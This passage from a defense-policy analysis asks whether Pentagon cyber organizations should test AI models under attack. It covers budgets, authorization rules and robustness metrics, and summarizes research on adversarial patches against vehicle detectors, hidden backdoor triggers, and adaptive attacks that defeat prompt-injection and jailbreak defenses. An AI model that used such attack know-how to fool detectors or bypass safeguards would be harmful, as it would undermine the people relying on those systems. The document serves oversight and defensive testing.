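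The general course could still help with incident response. If a detector misses trucks in one valley, drone crews who have heard of evasion attacks might report it rather than blame the lighting. For testing, the cyber workforce needs much more specialized training, and whether retrained cyber teams can test models well is a separate question.

### The workload of cyber red teams

Cyber red teams would most likely get the job of attacking models, and they have been short of people for years. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, pays for red teams to attack networks during military exercises. In its fiscal 2021 report, DOT&E described them as "stretched thin by high demand" and unable to routinely imitate sophisticated attacks (Breaking Defense, 2022). A year later it cited "persistent resource and personnel shortfalls", and in fiscal 2023 it asked for more red-team resources because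 commanders wanted more realistic enemies in their exercises.

The number of events has grown since then. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* lists 45 assessments for fiscal 2021, and its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists more than 70 for fiscal 2025. The office may not have counted the same way both years, and the later figure includes physical security checks and tabletop exercises, so not every assessment involved a red team attacking a network. The office has also tried to get more work from each red team. In six long-running campaigns during fiscal 2025, red teams kept their access to networks so they could support several commands' exercises at once.

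AI is a small part of this work. The categories in the office's list for fiscal 2025 add up to 72 events, and AI and machine learning appear once, among 17 assessments of special capabilities and projects. Six of those 17 were on one program, the Joint Fires Network. The office was still developing its methods for AI. It took part in an October 2024 event at a Navy warfare center that paired attacking and defending AI systems, and it hosted three working groups.

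*Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E's chapter in the same annual report, contains the most recent statement of what the teams lack. DOT&E wants more trained testers and more red teams to meet rising demand for adversarial cyber tests, and it wants cyber test teams to gain expertise in several technologies, including "AI and machine learning-based approaches to cyberspace attack and defense". According to GAO, DOT&E itself lost capacity to staff cuts.

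This wording concerns AI as a tool for attacking and defending networks, so it is not an official finding that red teams need to learn to attack models. For AI-enabled systems, the office separately requested staff with skills in software integration and data analytics to measure how well those systems perform and how risky they are. It did not ask for red-team members who can attack a model. If the Pentagon gave the red teams that job without more people, they would lose a week of network tests, which they already struggle to staff, for every week they spent on a range with painted trucks.

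### Priorities inside a cyber budget

The Army's small budget line also shows that this work can lose its funding inside a cyber program. For fiscal 2026 the Army cut its request from $10.1 million to $6.4 million and eliminated the money for the red team that was supposed to test its AI. According to HigherGov's summary of the request, the Army was shifting from new red-team assessments to fixing weaknesses that earlier ones had found. This is a sensible choice for someone responsible for the cybersecurity of weapon systems, who may have a long list of known flaws and only a few million dollars. The cut doesn't prove that the AI testing stopped, because the Army may have moved it to another budget line.

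Senior officials face the same choice on a larger scale. Sutton told Congress that AI models are vulnerable at every point in their supply chains, including through poisoned training data, and that securing them must be a priority. But the three core priorities she set for her office are combining cyber operations with other military operations, gaining an advantage in cyberspace, and building a better cyber force. Davies said her own office was focused on compliance as an output, and she wants to change that. An office that measures itself by compliance will find it easier to complete paperwork than to fund a week of drone flights.

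The resource half of premise 2 is therefore true if it refers only to capacity. A very small share of cyber organizations' money and positions would far exceed the spending on model attacks that outsiders can identify. But the pragmatic argument also requires their leaders to set that share aside and keep it there when networks need fixing, and the budget totals don't show that they would. Congress or the secretary could make this more likely by giving model testing its own budget line and positions. An AI test office could use the same money, though, so the case for putting model testing in a cyber organization would then depend more on the staff, legal powers and checkpoint already there.

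## Would cyber organizations bring the power to block a system or compel a fix?

According to Premise 2 of the pragmatic argument, cyber organizations also have legal powers and a checkpoint that programs cannot skip. The table below lists the four powers relevant to attacks on models, and cyber organizations clearly hold the first two.

| Power | Who holds it | What it can compel | Does it cover a model's behavior? |
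|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Authorizing officials, under CIO policy | A decision before the system runs | Only if the official sees attack test results |
| Directives on national security systems | NSA director in emergencies; otherwise the Committee on National Security Systems | Action on a system under threat | It can take a model out of use but cannot repair it |
| Contract terms under section 1513 | The secretary, through procurement rules | Security practices at the contractor | Mainly theft, tampering and poisoning |
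| Incident reporting under section 1501 of the House bill | An official the secretary would choose | A corrective plan, in the most serious cases | Yes, if Congress enacts it |

### What an authorization guarantees

An authorization to operate is a decision about residual risk, the risk that remains after a program has put its security measures in place. The authorizing official reads a file of evidence and decides whether the mission justifies that risk.

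The official can authorize a system that still has problems. The *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), which the Pentagon's CIO revised in July 2025, gives the official two choices when a program cannot fix a serious scan finding before deployment. The official can withhold authorization, or can record the weakness in a plan for dealing with it later and explain why the system should run anyway. The checkpoint therefore ensures that a named person makes the decision, but that person may still approve a detector that cannot withstand an attack.

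That decision mostly concerns the equipment around the model. DoD distinguishes a model from its "infrastructure layer", the computers, storage and networks that host it. Only the infrastructure needs an authorization. A cybersecurity team assesses the model and adds the evidence to the infrastructure's file. DoD also states that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions.

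Adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorization either, unless the official decides that the risk has changed. A contractor who retrained the detector every week could put about fifty versions a year into service under one authorization, and each version might fail on different paint schemes. If the official required a new authorization for each one, the updates would probably stop.

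### Evasion and poisoning in the Pentagon's guidance

DoD does take attacks on models into account. The biggest change from the guide's first version, dated July 2024, was a list of controls to consider when assessing models. A control is a single security requirement, such as multifactor login or penetration testing. The CIO's office relied heavily on ATLAS to identify threats. ATLAS is a public catalog of attacks on AI systems that the research organization MITRE maintains.

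DoD's guide lists evasion as one of 23 threats to AI systems in use, along with misconfiguration and theft of intellectual property. It recommends the same response to all of them, securing the system's environment through configuration control, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. These measures would make it harder for the enemy to steal the detector and design a paint scheme against it, but they would not help if the enemy used a substitute model to design the scheme. The suggested controls also include checking that inputs are valid, but a picture of a painted truck would pass this check because it is a valid picture.

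Monitoring is more promising, since DoD wants programs to watch for departures from a model's trained behavior. But when the detector misses a truck, it draws no box, and the log entry for that frame may look the same as one for an empty road. To notice the miss, someone would have to compare the footage with what was there.

DoD deals with poisoning better. It describes an attacker who plants a backdoor by adding training data, changing labels or altering the learning process, and it responds by restricting access to training data, recording where the data came from and monitoring the training. These measures could stop an intruder on the contractor's servers. They would be less effective if the doctored photographs arrived in a collection from a reputable supplier, because a record of origin identifies who supplied the pictures but doesn't reveal whether somebody put orange squares on the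 tanks.

An assessor who wanted attack tests could find support in the guide. Its controls for model development include penetration testing and testing by the developer, and DoD wants the model's test results in the authorization file. However, programs choose the suggested controls that suit them, and DoD leaves expectations about performance to the chief AI office, so an official could follow the 2025 guide conscientiously without learning how the detector handles a painted truck. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a more automated process to replace the risk framework on which the guide is based, and the policy required by section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 act could be stricter.

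### Two versions of the same control

Suppose testers fly the drone over ordinary trucks 200 times and the detector labels them correctly 188 times, or 94%. They then paint the trucks with patterns designed against the detector, and it gets only 62 of 200 right. Its robust accuracy, the share of cases a model still gets right under a specified attack, is

$$\frac{62}{200} = 31\%$$

In the first version, the control requires evidence that the contractor has done adversarial testing, so the contractor attaches the test report. A cyber assessor confirms that the report describes an attack on the detector and marks the control as satisfied. The authorizing official sees no open findings and signs. The 31% is in an appendix, and everyone has followed the rules. A contractor who had tested the detector only against random specks in the image, a much weaker attack, would also have passed.

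In the second version, the control requires a robust accuracy of at least 80% against patterns designed by a team with full access to the detector, so the 31% in the same report is now a failure. The official can refuse to sign until the contractor improves the detector. If commanders need the drone this month, the official can instead let it fly on condition that an operator watches the raw video, and set a date for a retest, but must explain in writing why 31% is acceptable for now. The requirement doesn't by itself make the detector more robust, but it stops the official from approving the detector without addressing the test result.

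The second version is much more useful, but it requires technical decisions that the first doesn't. Somebody has to choose the 80% figure and the attacks, and keep the attacks from the contractor, who could otherwise train the detector on those exact patterns. DoD expects the chief AI office and the owners of AI systems to set thresholds for how well models must work in service. Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that each service's test authority decides for itself what evidence is sufficient and which attack scenarios are necessary. Courtney found no joint standard for either. Cyber organizations control the checkpoint but have no agreed threshold to enforce there.

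NIST and MITRE are working on AI controls that an authorizing official could use. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) list "control overlays", which adapt standard security controls to particular kinds of AI. One is for classification, which is part of what the detector does. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* is a framework for taking AI-specific threats into account when assessors select and check controls. If these controls only require a contractor to have considered evasion, the detector will pass as easily as it did in the first version.

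### Directives from the NSA director and the committee

An authorization is most useful before a system enters service, but a directive can be faster after that. The NSA's standing directives are moving to the Committee on National Security Systems, which leaves the NSA director with sole authority only over emergency directives.

In December 2020, after hackers compromised the SolarWinds Orion network software, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an emergency directive ordering civilian agencies to disconnect affected versions or turn them off. The order was specific, and an agency could check whether it had complied.

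A poisoned model file could call for the same kind of order. If researchers found a backdoor in the published model that the drone's contractor started from, the NSA director could order agencies to find and stop using every system built on it. An AI assurance office without that power could only ask each program to do so. The order would work only if agencies knew which of their systems were built on the published model, which is a good reason to record each system's starting model in its authorization file.

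If the detector is vulnerable to evasion, the director could only order units to stop relying on it, because there is no patch for them to install.

Within the Pentagon, Cyber Command has a more routine version of this power. According to DoD, AI systems in service undergo security scans under Cyber Command's task orders, and their owners should patch the vulnerabilities in its alerts. This works well for known flaws in commercial software. A software scan will not detect a paint scheme that fools a model, so Cyber Command would have to learn of it from a drone crew or a tester.

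### Section 1513 and contractor certification

Authorization and directives apply to the government's use of a system, but the contractor has the training data and can retrain the detector. A contract can require the contractor to act. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces a provision in which Congress directs the secretary of defense to write a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The secretary must then change the procurement rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow it. The framework applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such AI, and it covers the training data and the model's weights as well as the code.

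Congress also told the secretary to build on existing cybersecurity frameworks as far as feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's program for checking contractors' cybersecurity. Congress therefore favored handling contractors' model security within the existing cybersecurity system.

Section 1513 covers attacks on models unevenly. Congress names data poisoning, which section 1512 omits, along with adversarial tampering and the theft of AI systems. But security has to be proportional to the risk from a technology "being stolen or tampered with", and a crew that paints its own truck to fool a detector neither steals the detector nor tampers with it. The secretary could still include evasion, because the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security. The secretary also has to give priority to the most capable AI systems, which might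 interest hackers most. These are probably large language models, so a small vehicle detector could be a low priority.

*CMMC For AI?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes CMMC as an assessment model for defense contractors that handle certain kinds of regulated data. A certificate is evidence that a company protects that data, but a company with excellent security could still deliver a detector that fails whenever someone paints a truck. For certification to cover such failures, the Pentagon would have to add a requirement for the product itself.

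Extending a cyber framework to AI could also take a long time. Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, only for a progress update to Congress by June 16, 2026. Crowell & Moring note that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and became final in autumn 2025. That act became law in December 2019, so CMMC took nearly six years. At the same pace, an AI version would arrive in late 2031. This counts against premise 3 of the pragmatic argument, that using existing institutions saves years, because extending a cyber framework might take longer than staffing a new test office.

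The Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase on July 13, 2026, about four months before it was due to begin, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. For AI, the secretary must also weigh the benefits of any new requirement against the drawbacks of slowing development. A contractor could cite that clause to object to expensive attack tests.

A program office can already write the 80% threshold into its own contract and refuse to accept a detector that fails to meet it. It would need competent testers, but they could come from an AI test office as easily as from a cyber organization.

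### Reporting failures and proving repairs

The most direct power to compel a fix is proposed in section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act. The section would create a central program for reporting and correcting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own version by mid-October. The final text may not include section 1501.

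The committee's definitions clearly cover a model's behavior. An incident includes any event in which an AI system "materially degrades mission performance or reliability", in real use or in a realistic test. A vulnerability includes an exploitable weakness that could materially affect performance. Neither definition requires an intruder, so if the detector kept missing trucks in one valley, the crew would have to report it whether the cause was enemy paint or bad light. The program would also protect contractors and service members who made reports in good faith, and it would have a way to get logs and model information to investigators.

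The response would depend on how the official in charge classified the problem. The draft requires no particular response to a local problem. For a program-level problem, the official would coordinate whatever response the secretary considered appropriate, such as retesting or limits on use. Only a problem that needed a Department-wide response would automatically require a corrective action plan and checks before the system could continue in use.

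The valley problem would probably be program-level if only one type of drone had it. If investigators then traced it to a backdoor in the published model and found that nine other programs had started from the same model, the official would have good reason to classify it as Department-wide, and each program would need a plan.

Even then, the committee would require validation only that the mitigation measures in the plan, "if any", have been "implemented". If the plan was to retrain the detector on 5,000 photographs of painted trucks, the contractor could comply by showing that it had done so. The draft does not require the retrained detector to pass a new attack test. The official could add one, since the committee lists retesting among the responses. For evasion, that test would be the only part of the process that showed whether the repair had worked.

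The committee put the program in the bill's cybersecurity subtitle but did not say who should run it. The secretary could choose a cyber official, the chief AI officer or someone else. Cyber organizations have experience with vulnerability reports, but the power to block a system or compel a fix would belong to whomever the secretary chose.

A separate Senate bill would give the Pentagon more information about large AI suppliers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, which would cover contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery, and vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding them material. This could help with the language model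 at headquarters, but the company behind the drone's detector might well be too small to qualify. Being told about a weakness also wouldn't give the Pentagon the power to make the supplier fix it.

### Pressure to sign sooner

Authorization is the most important of these powers for the pragmatic argument, and the Pentagon's leaders want it to delay fewer systems. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that lists authorizations to operate, testing, and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. The Department of War (2026) wrote in it that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy directs the chief AI office to arrange for new models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models.

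Hegseth created a monthly Barrier Removal Board under the official in charge of research and engineering. The board can waive requirements that are not in statute and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. In a speech that Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" and said, "we are blowing up these barriers".

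This is a serious objection to premise 2, because most of what would make the checkpoint useful against attacks on models is not in statute. The rule that every system needs an authorization comes from a DoD instruction, so the board could apparently waive it for a particular system, although federal law would still require DoD to protect that system. An 80% threshold in a CIO policy would be even easier to waive. Congress required DoD to have a policy on AI security but did not put any threshold into law.

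Authorization also takes longer than the strategy's new standard of 30 days. Courtney found that it routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. If officials have to close that gap quickly, tests that take a week on a range with trucks and paint are an obvious thing to cut. They are expensive, few officials know how to judge them, and no scan will show that they were skipped.

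The House bill's deployment framework (also Section 1512) could write the 30-day goal into law for platforms that serve many parts of the department. The framework would have to comply with existing test requirements, but the only metrics the House Armed Services Committee specifies measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update a system. The chief AI office would report every year through 2030 on progress toward 30 days, but would not have to report how often testers broke the models. Those rules would give the office a strong incentive to choose quick tests.

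Authorization can be faster without being weaker. The framework would let programs reuse evidence from earlier authorizations, which could save weeks of paperwork on the infrastructure layer and leave more time to test the model by attacking it. The Army started Project Gatekeeper on October 23, 2026 to speed up its approval of vendors' software, and plans to have advanced AI models help with the security testing, according to Mitchell (2026) in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*. If automation handles the routine checks, human assessors could spend their time on harder ones, provided their managers ask them to.

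The checkpoint also still existed in late summer. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work on August 31 after months of security testing. This was more than seven months after Hegseth announced the 30-day goal. The pressure to move faster is real, but there has also been some movement the other way. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the White House's June directives, which include Memorandum 11, as a turn toward caution.

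Advocates of the cyber placement can reasonably reply that even a weakened checkpoint has more power than an advisory office. If an advisory office finds that the detector fails on painted trucks, the drone still flies unless somebody decides to stop it, whereas a checkpoint keeps it grounded until somebody decides to let it fly. That default matters a lot because busy people leave many things undecided. The Barrier Removal Board can change the outcome at the checkpoint, but Courtney describes it as acting case by case, after an obstacle has come up, so somebody has to request each waiver and somebody has to grant it.

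The chief AI office's record on Responsible AI, the Pentagon's program for making AI safe and trustworthy, supports this reply. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* found that the office had principal responsibility for overseeing the program but had trouble with collaboration and staffing. GAO recommended that the office define the roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency of its forum for resolving problems. A forum that still lacks these basics is unlikely to stop a drone that a commander wants.

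But the reply compares cyber organizations with the weakest kind of alternative. The chief AI office already has some power, including the authority to direct the release of the department's data, and Congress could give an AI test office a veto. A checkpoint can also do harm if it approves models without testing them under attack, because a commander may take "authorized" to mean that somebody checked the detector, and so trust it more than if it had never gone through the process.

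Cyber organizations can block a system, but they have much less power to get a model's behavior fixed. For the checkpoint to protect the drone, somebody outside the program has to set a robust-accuracy threshold and test the model against it, and the official has to see the result. Congress could require that test by statute and let specialists set the threshold, so that the board could waive the threshold but not the test.

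## What do tests of a machine learning model measure that a cybersecurity assessment does not?

A robustness test measures the percentage of answers a model gets right while someone is trying to fool it. In a cybersecurity assessment, people look for ways into a system and list the flaws they find. If cyber organizations became responsible for attacks on models but ran only the assessments they already know, authorizing officials would never see that percentage.

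### A cybersecurity assessment of the drone

The program office and the assessors first agree on what the assessors may attack, when and how. For the drone, the targets might include the ground station, radio link, maintenance laptops and the server that stores the model file. The assessors scan these targets with software that compares their programs and settings against a catalog of known flaws. Scanners raise false alarms and miss flaws that nobody has cataloged, so the assessors also try to break in themselves.

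Assessors write up each flaw as a finding, with steps to reproduce it and a severity rating, often a score from 0 to 10. Suppose they report 12 findings, and the worst two are a default password on the ground station and a server setting that lets any user replace the model file. The contractor changes the password, restricts the server and installs updates that fix the other ten. The assessors then repeat each attack. All 12 fail, so they mark every finding closed.

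Cybersecurity work also protects the detector, because an enemy who can replace the model file can defeat it without using paint. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes strong cyber defense as the first line of defense against "many (probably most)" attacks on AI models. It also recommends adding attacks on the AI component to traditional cybersecurity testing.

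### How a robustness test works

Testers begin by stating what the attacker knows, because the score means little without it. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a simple image classifier that was right 73% of the time, then attacked it assuming five levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with full access cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had to collect separate training pictures and guessed the model's design wrongly still cut it to 18%. Keeping the model secret preserved only 10 percentage points of accuracy. However, the researchers used small pictures and a basic attack, and the figures for a drone could be quite different.

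The testers also state what the attacker may change. Laboratory tests on photographs commonly let the attacker change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. For the drone, a more sensible rule would allow any printable pattern that fits on a truck roof. Tests of language models need similar rules. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a test for AI agents that browse the web, lets the attacker show the agent misleading pop-ups and query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds. It rules out changes to individual pixels and attacks through a hacked browser. An attack that triggers the defense's alarm counts as a success only if the agent has already taken the harmful action.

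With the rules settled, the testers measure clean accuracy, the share of unaltered cases the model gets right, and then robust accuracy, for which the formula is:

$$A_{\text{rob}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of test pictures, $x_i$ is one of them, and $y_i$ is its right answer. The model is $f$, the attacker's change is $\delta$, and $\Delta$ is the set of all permitted changes. The bracketed term is 1 if the model gets the altered picture right and 0 otherwise. The minimum means that the attacker picks the worst permitted change, so a picture counts as correct only if no permitted change makes the model get it wrong. If $\Delta$ contains only "no change", the formula gives clean accuracy.

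Testers cannot try every pattern that fits on a roof, so they search for patterns that fool the model and report its accuracy against the ones they find. This measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better search can lower the score on the same pictures but cannot raise it. A high score may only mean that the testers' search was weak.

The formula can also slightly understate how well the detector resists a real attack, because it lets the attacker choose a new pattern for every picture. A real crew paints a truck once, and that pattern has to work from every angle. Testers can impose the same limit by requiring one pattern across all pictures of a truck, which gives the detector a score at least as high.

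A weak search for attacks makes the model look more robust than it is, so the testers repeat the measurement with adaptive attacks. They also need physical trials, because a pattern that works on a screen may fail on a truck. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) gave the attacker full knowledge of a vehicle detector and filmed printed patterns from about 40 and 60 meters up. In digital tests, patterns on the ground around a car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 86% on average, compared with 73% for a pattern on the roof.

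Outdoors, the roof pattern reduced the detector's confidence more than the ground patterns did, the reverse of the on-screen result. In the street trials, the roof pattern left 20% to 34% of the detector's original confidence, while the ground patterns left 43% to 75%. Light also affected the results. In a car park, a roof pattern left 21% of the confidence in one shaded test and 75% in one sunny test. A tester who had used only the on-screen results would have warned the drone's operators that the ground patterns were the greater threat.

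### 1,000 pictures and 60 trials

Suppose the contractor adds a filter that smooths out garish patterns before a picture reaches the drone's detector. Testers collect 1,000 aerial photographs with one truck in each. They run the detector on the unaltered pictures, then add patterns from an existing collection (a fixed attack), and finally add patterns that they designed to survive the filter (an adaptive attack). They also print the adaptive pattern, put it on real trucks and fly the drone over them 60 times. These invented results are separate from the 31% in the earlier authorization example:

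| Test | Trucks found | Rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unaltered pictures | 940 | 94% | ±1.5 points |
| 1,000 pictures, fixed attack | 610 | 61% | ±3 points |
| 1,000 pictures, adaptive attack | 230 | 23% | ±2.6 points |
| 60 physical trials, adaptive pattern | 14 | 23% | ±11 points |

The margins come from the standard approximation for a proportion, where $p$ is the rate and $n$ is the number of independent trials:

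$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the adaptive attack on 1,000 pictures, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.23\times0.77/1000}$, or about 0.026. With only 60 trials it is about 0.11, so the physical result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 12% to 34%. That is precise enough to show that the detector fails an 80% requirement, but not to show that it fails a 30% requirement, as the test on 1,000 pictures clearly does. Reducing the physical margin to 3 points would take about 760 trials, or nearly 13 weeks on the range for a team that can do 60 a week.

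Filming for longer does not replace running more separate trials, because neighboring frames are nearly the same picture and carry much less information than the same number of trials. Woo and Lee recorded 5,225 frames in their street trials, but at 25 frames a second that is about three and a half minutes of video. Repeated flights in morning sun also provide little information about results in afternoon shade.

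The testers should also record false alarms, because a detector that drew a box around everything would be useless even though it would find all 1,000 trucks under any attack.

The drone has passed its cybersecurity assessment with all 12 findings closed. An authorizing official who sees only that result has correct information about the ground station, radio link, laptops and server, but no reason to suspect that a painted truck gets past the detector about three times out of four. An official who sees only the result of the fixed attack is also badly informed, because 61% might seem tolerable for a drone whose operator watches the video.

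### Testing for hidden triggers

A detector can have high robust accuracy and still contain a backdoor. Testers look for patterns that make the detector fail, within limits they set, and may never try the backdoor's trigger, such as a small orange square on a tank's hull. To test for a backdoor, they have to examine the model without knowing what the trigger is or whether one exists.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how a US intelligence research program evaluated methods for detecting hidden triggers in models. Evaluators trained many models, some clean and some with triggers, and NIST kept a sealed set on its own computers. Research teams submitted detection software without seeing the sealed models. A second sealed set let the evaluators check whether the teams had merely tuned their software to the first.

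The main score was the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the software rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a round on models that detect Android malware, the best existing method the evaluators tried scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one kind of poisoning. If a program office bought this software because of its overall score and the enemy used that kind of poisoning, the software's results could be close to guessing.

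The teams developed two main approaches. Some looked for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model, which is fast but works poorly on large models. Others worked backward from the model's behavior to find an input that sets off the trigger, which takes far more computing but was arguably more successful. Methods that worked on images often failed on language. Some clean models also had "natural" triggers, which are shortcuts learned from ordinary data that an attacker could exploit in the same way. A tester who finds that an orange square fools the detector may therefore be unable to tell whether someone planted that trigger.

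Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a trigger an unsolved problem. Their program scored repairs on how much they reduced the trigger's effect and how much they reduced the model's ordinary ability.

### Defenses under adaptive attack

Researchers have often seen worse falls than the one from 61% to 23% in the drone example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got past seven of the nine defenses that one leading conference accepted that year. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), those seven had disrupted the usual search for an input that fools the model without making the model robust. Someone who tested them with the usual search would have concluded that the defenses worked.

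The same has happened with language models. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated all eight defenses tested, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) puts the attacks' success rates above 50%.

The largest demonstration is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defenses were near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defense for AI agents, the reported success rate on a standard set of attacks was 2%, and the researchers reached 96% in the same setting. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected group of scenarios, the human attackers collectively succeeded every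 time, while the researchers' automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

An enemy who leaves a laptop for the headquarters language model to read would have a harder task, because most of the automated attacks learned from the defended system's responses, and the enemy gets no such feedback. But this gives the defender only limited protection. One of the 12 defenses relies on a check that is meant to be secret. An attack designed without knowledge of the check still succeeded 76% of the time, and knowledge of it raised the rate to 95%.

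A standard test can overstate how well a defense works. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that have a spare "dummy" label for every real one. If an attack changes a picture's label from "truck" to "dummy truck", the model converts the answer back to "truck". AutoAttack, the field's standard set of attacks, is designed only to get the picture out of "truck", so the picture often ends up in "dummy truck". A leading defense of this kind had a robust accuracy of 58.6% under AutoAttack, but 29.5% under an attack that took the dummy labels into account.

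The data set that Yu and colleagues used has 10,000 test pictures, which gives a sampling margin of about 1 point, but the choice of attack changed the result by 29 points. In another comparison, a single defended model scored between 26% and 72% across six attacks. The margins in the drone example don't include this source of error, which no formula can calculate because it depends on how good the test team's attackers are.

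Some defenses do better. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defense against attackers who can only query a model and read its confidence scores. The defense kept its performance under two adaptive attacks, even when the researchers counted whichever attack did better. But two attacks are few, and Nasr and colleagues point out that surviving this kind of test does not prove a defense is robust. A program office could reasonably use such a defense and still plan for it to be broken.

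NIST names three kinds of defense that have remained effective: training a model on attacked examples, averaging its answers over noisy copies of the input, and mathematically verifying its output. Training on attacked examples reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and mathematical verification is hard to apply to large models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* adds that training on one kind of attack does not protect a model against other kinds, so a detector trained to resist tiny pixel changes might still miss a painted truck.

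### Robustness results in a cyber process

Unlike the default password on the ground station, which can be removed, the detector's weakness only becomes more or less common, and no particular percentage means the finding is closed. Cybersecurity staff already use rates for some things, such as the share of employees who click on a fake phishing email, but their usual retest could still mislead them. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that attack success rates for language models vary between sessions and may not be reproducible.

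Suppose a hidden instruction gets past the headquarters model's defenses 3 times in 10. An assessor who repeats the attack once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail and might then close the finding. The chance of ten failures in a row is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, so ten attempts would be a much more reliable test.

Repairs also differ, because a patch usually leaves the rest of a program alone, while retraining adjusts the whole model. Hoffman (2021) notes in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* that measures to secure a model often change its responses in ways that are hard to predict. The contractor might retrain the detector to withstand one pattern and find that it now misses trucks in snow. The retest therefore has to cover ordinary pictures and newly designed attacks as well as the attack that prompted the repair.

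Retraining can work well against a known attack. In the RAND study, Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images. The model's average precision, a combined measure of finding and identifying vehicles, fell from 57% to 32%, then recovered to 56% after they retrained it on such images. They suggest that once a military has detected an attack, updating the model against that specific example is often trivial. But Nasr and colleagues found that training against a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection from new ones, so a new attack may require another round of retraining. AFCEA's *Securing Machine Learning Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points out that the expense also gives owners a reason to put retraining off.

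A third difference is that making a model more robust usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Hoffman gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. An attacker can exploit this by adding snow to a picture of a husky. Training the model to ignore snow stops this attack but also removes a clue that was usually right. NIST calls the trade-off "inherent", and Vassilev of NIST has told organizations in a presentation that they cannot maximize both qualities and must decide which matters more. In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every input in a way the attacker could not easily copy, which made the attacks much less effective but cut the model's accuracy by 20%.

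For the drone, suppose the contractor offers a hardened detector that finds 88% of ordinary trucks and 55% of painted ones, against 94% and 23% for the current detector. If the enemy paints a share $q$ of its trucks, the hardened detector finds more trucks overall when

$$0.88(1-q)+0.55q>0.94(1-q)+0.23q$$

which works out to $q$ above about 16%. If the enemy paints one truck in twenty, the current detector is better on this measure. If it paints one in three, the hardened detector is better. The calculation treats all trucks as equally important, and an enemy would probably paint the ones carrying missiles first, which favors hardening. Deciding this takes intelligence about the enemy and a commander's view of which misses matter most. A severity score from 0 to 10 does not contain either.

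Robustness results also go out of date quickly. The 23% applies only until the contractor next retrains the detector, which then needs a new round of attacks. Srivastava and colleagues say that red teaming has to be repeated when an application's structure changes. Cybersecurity assessments go out of date too, whenever somebody discovers a new flaw in old software, but a scanner can usually check every affected machine within hours.

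Test results can become outdated even if nobody changes the model, because attacks improve. The dummy-label defense had not changed when its score fell by half. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI can break image defenses by itself, notes that experts already regard such defenses as much easier to break than traditional security systems. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the paper proposes such automated attacks as the minimum standard for testing a defense. Automation should reduce the work of retesting, but it also makes it easier for an enemy to look for attacks that the last test missed.

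### Easier attacks and field trials

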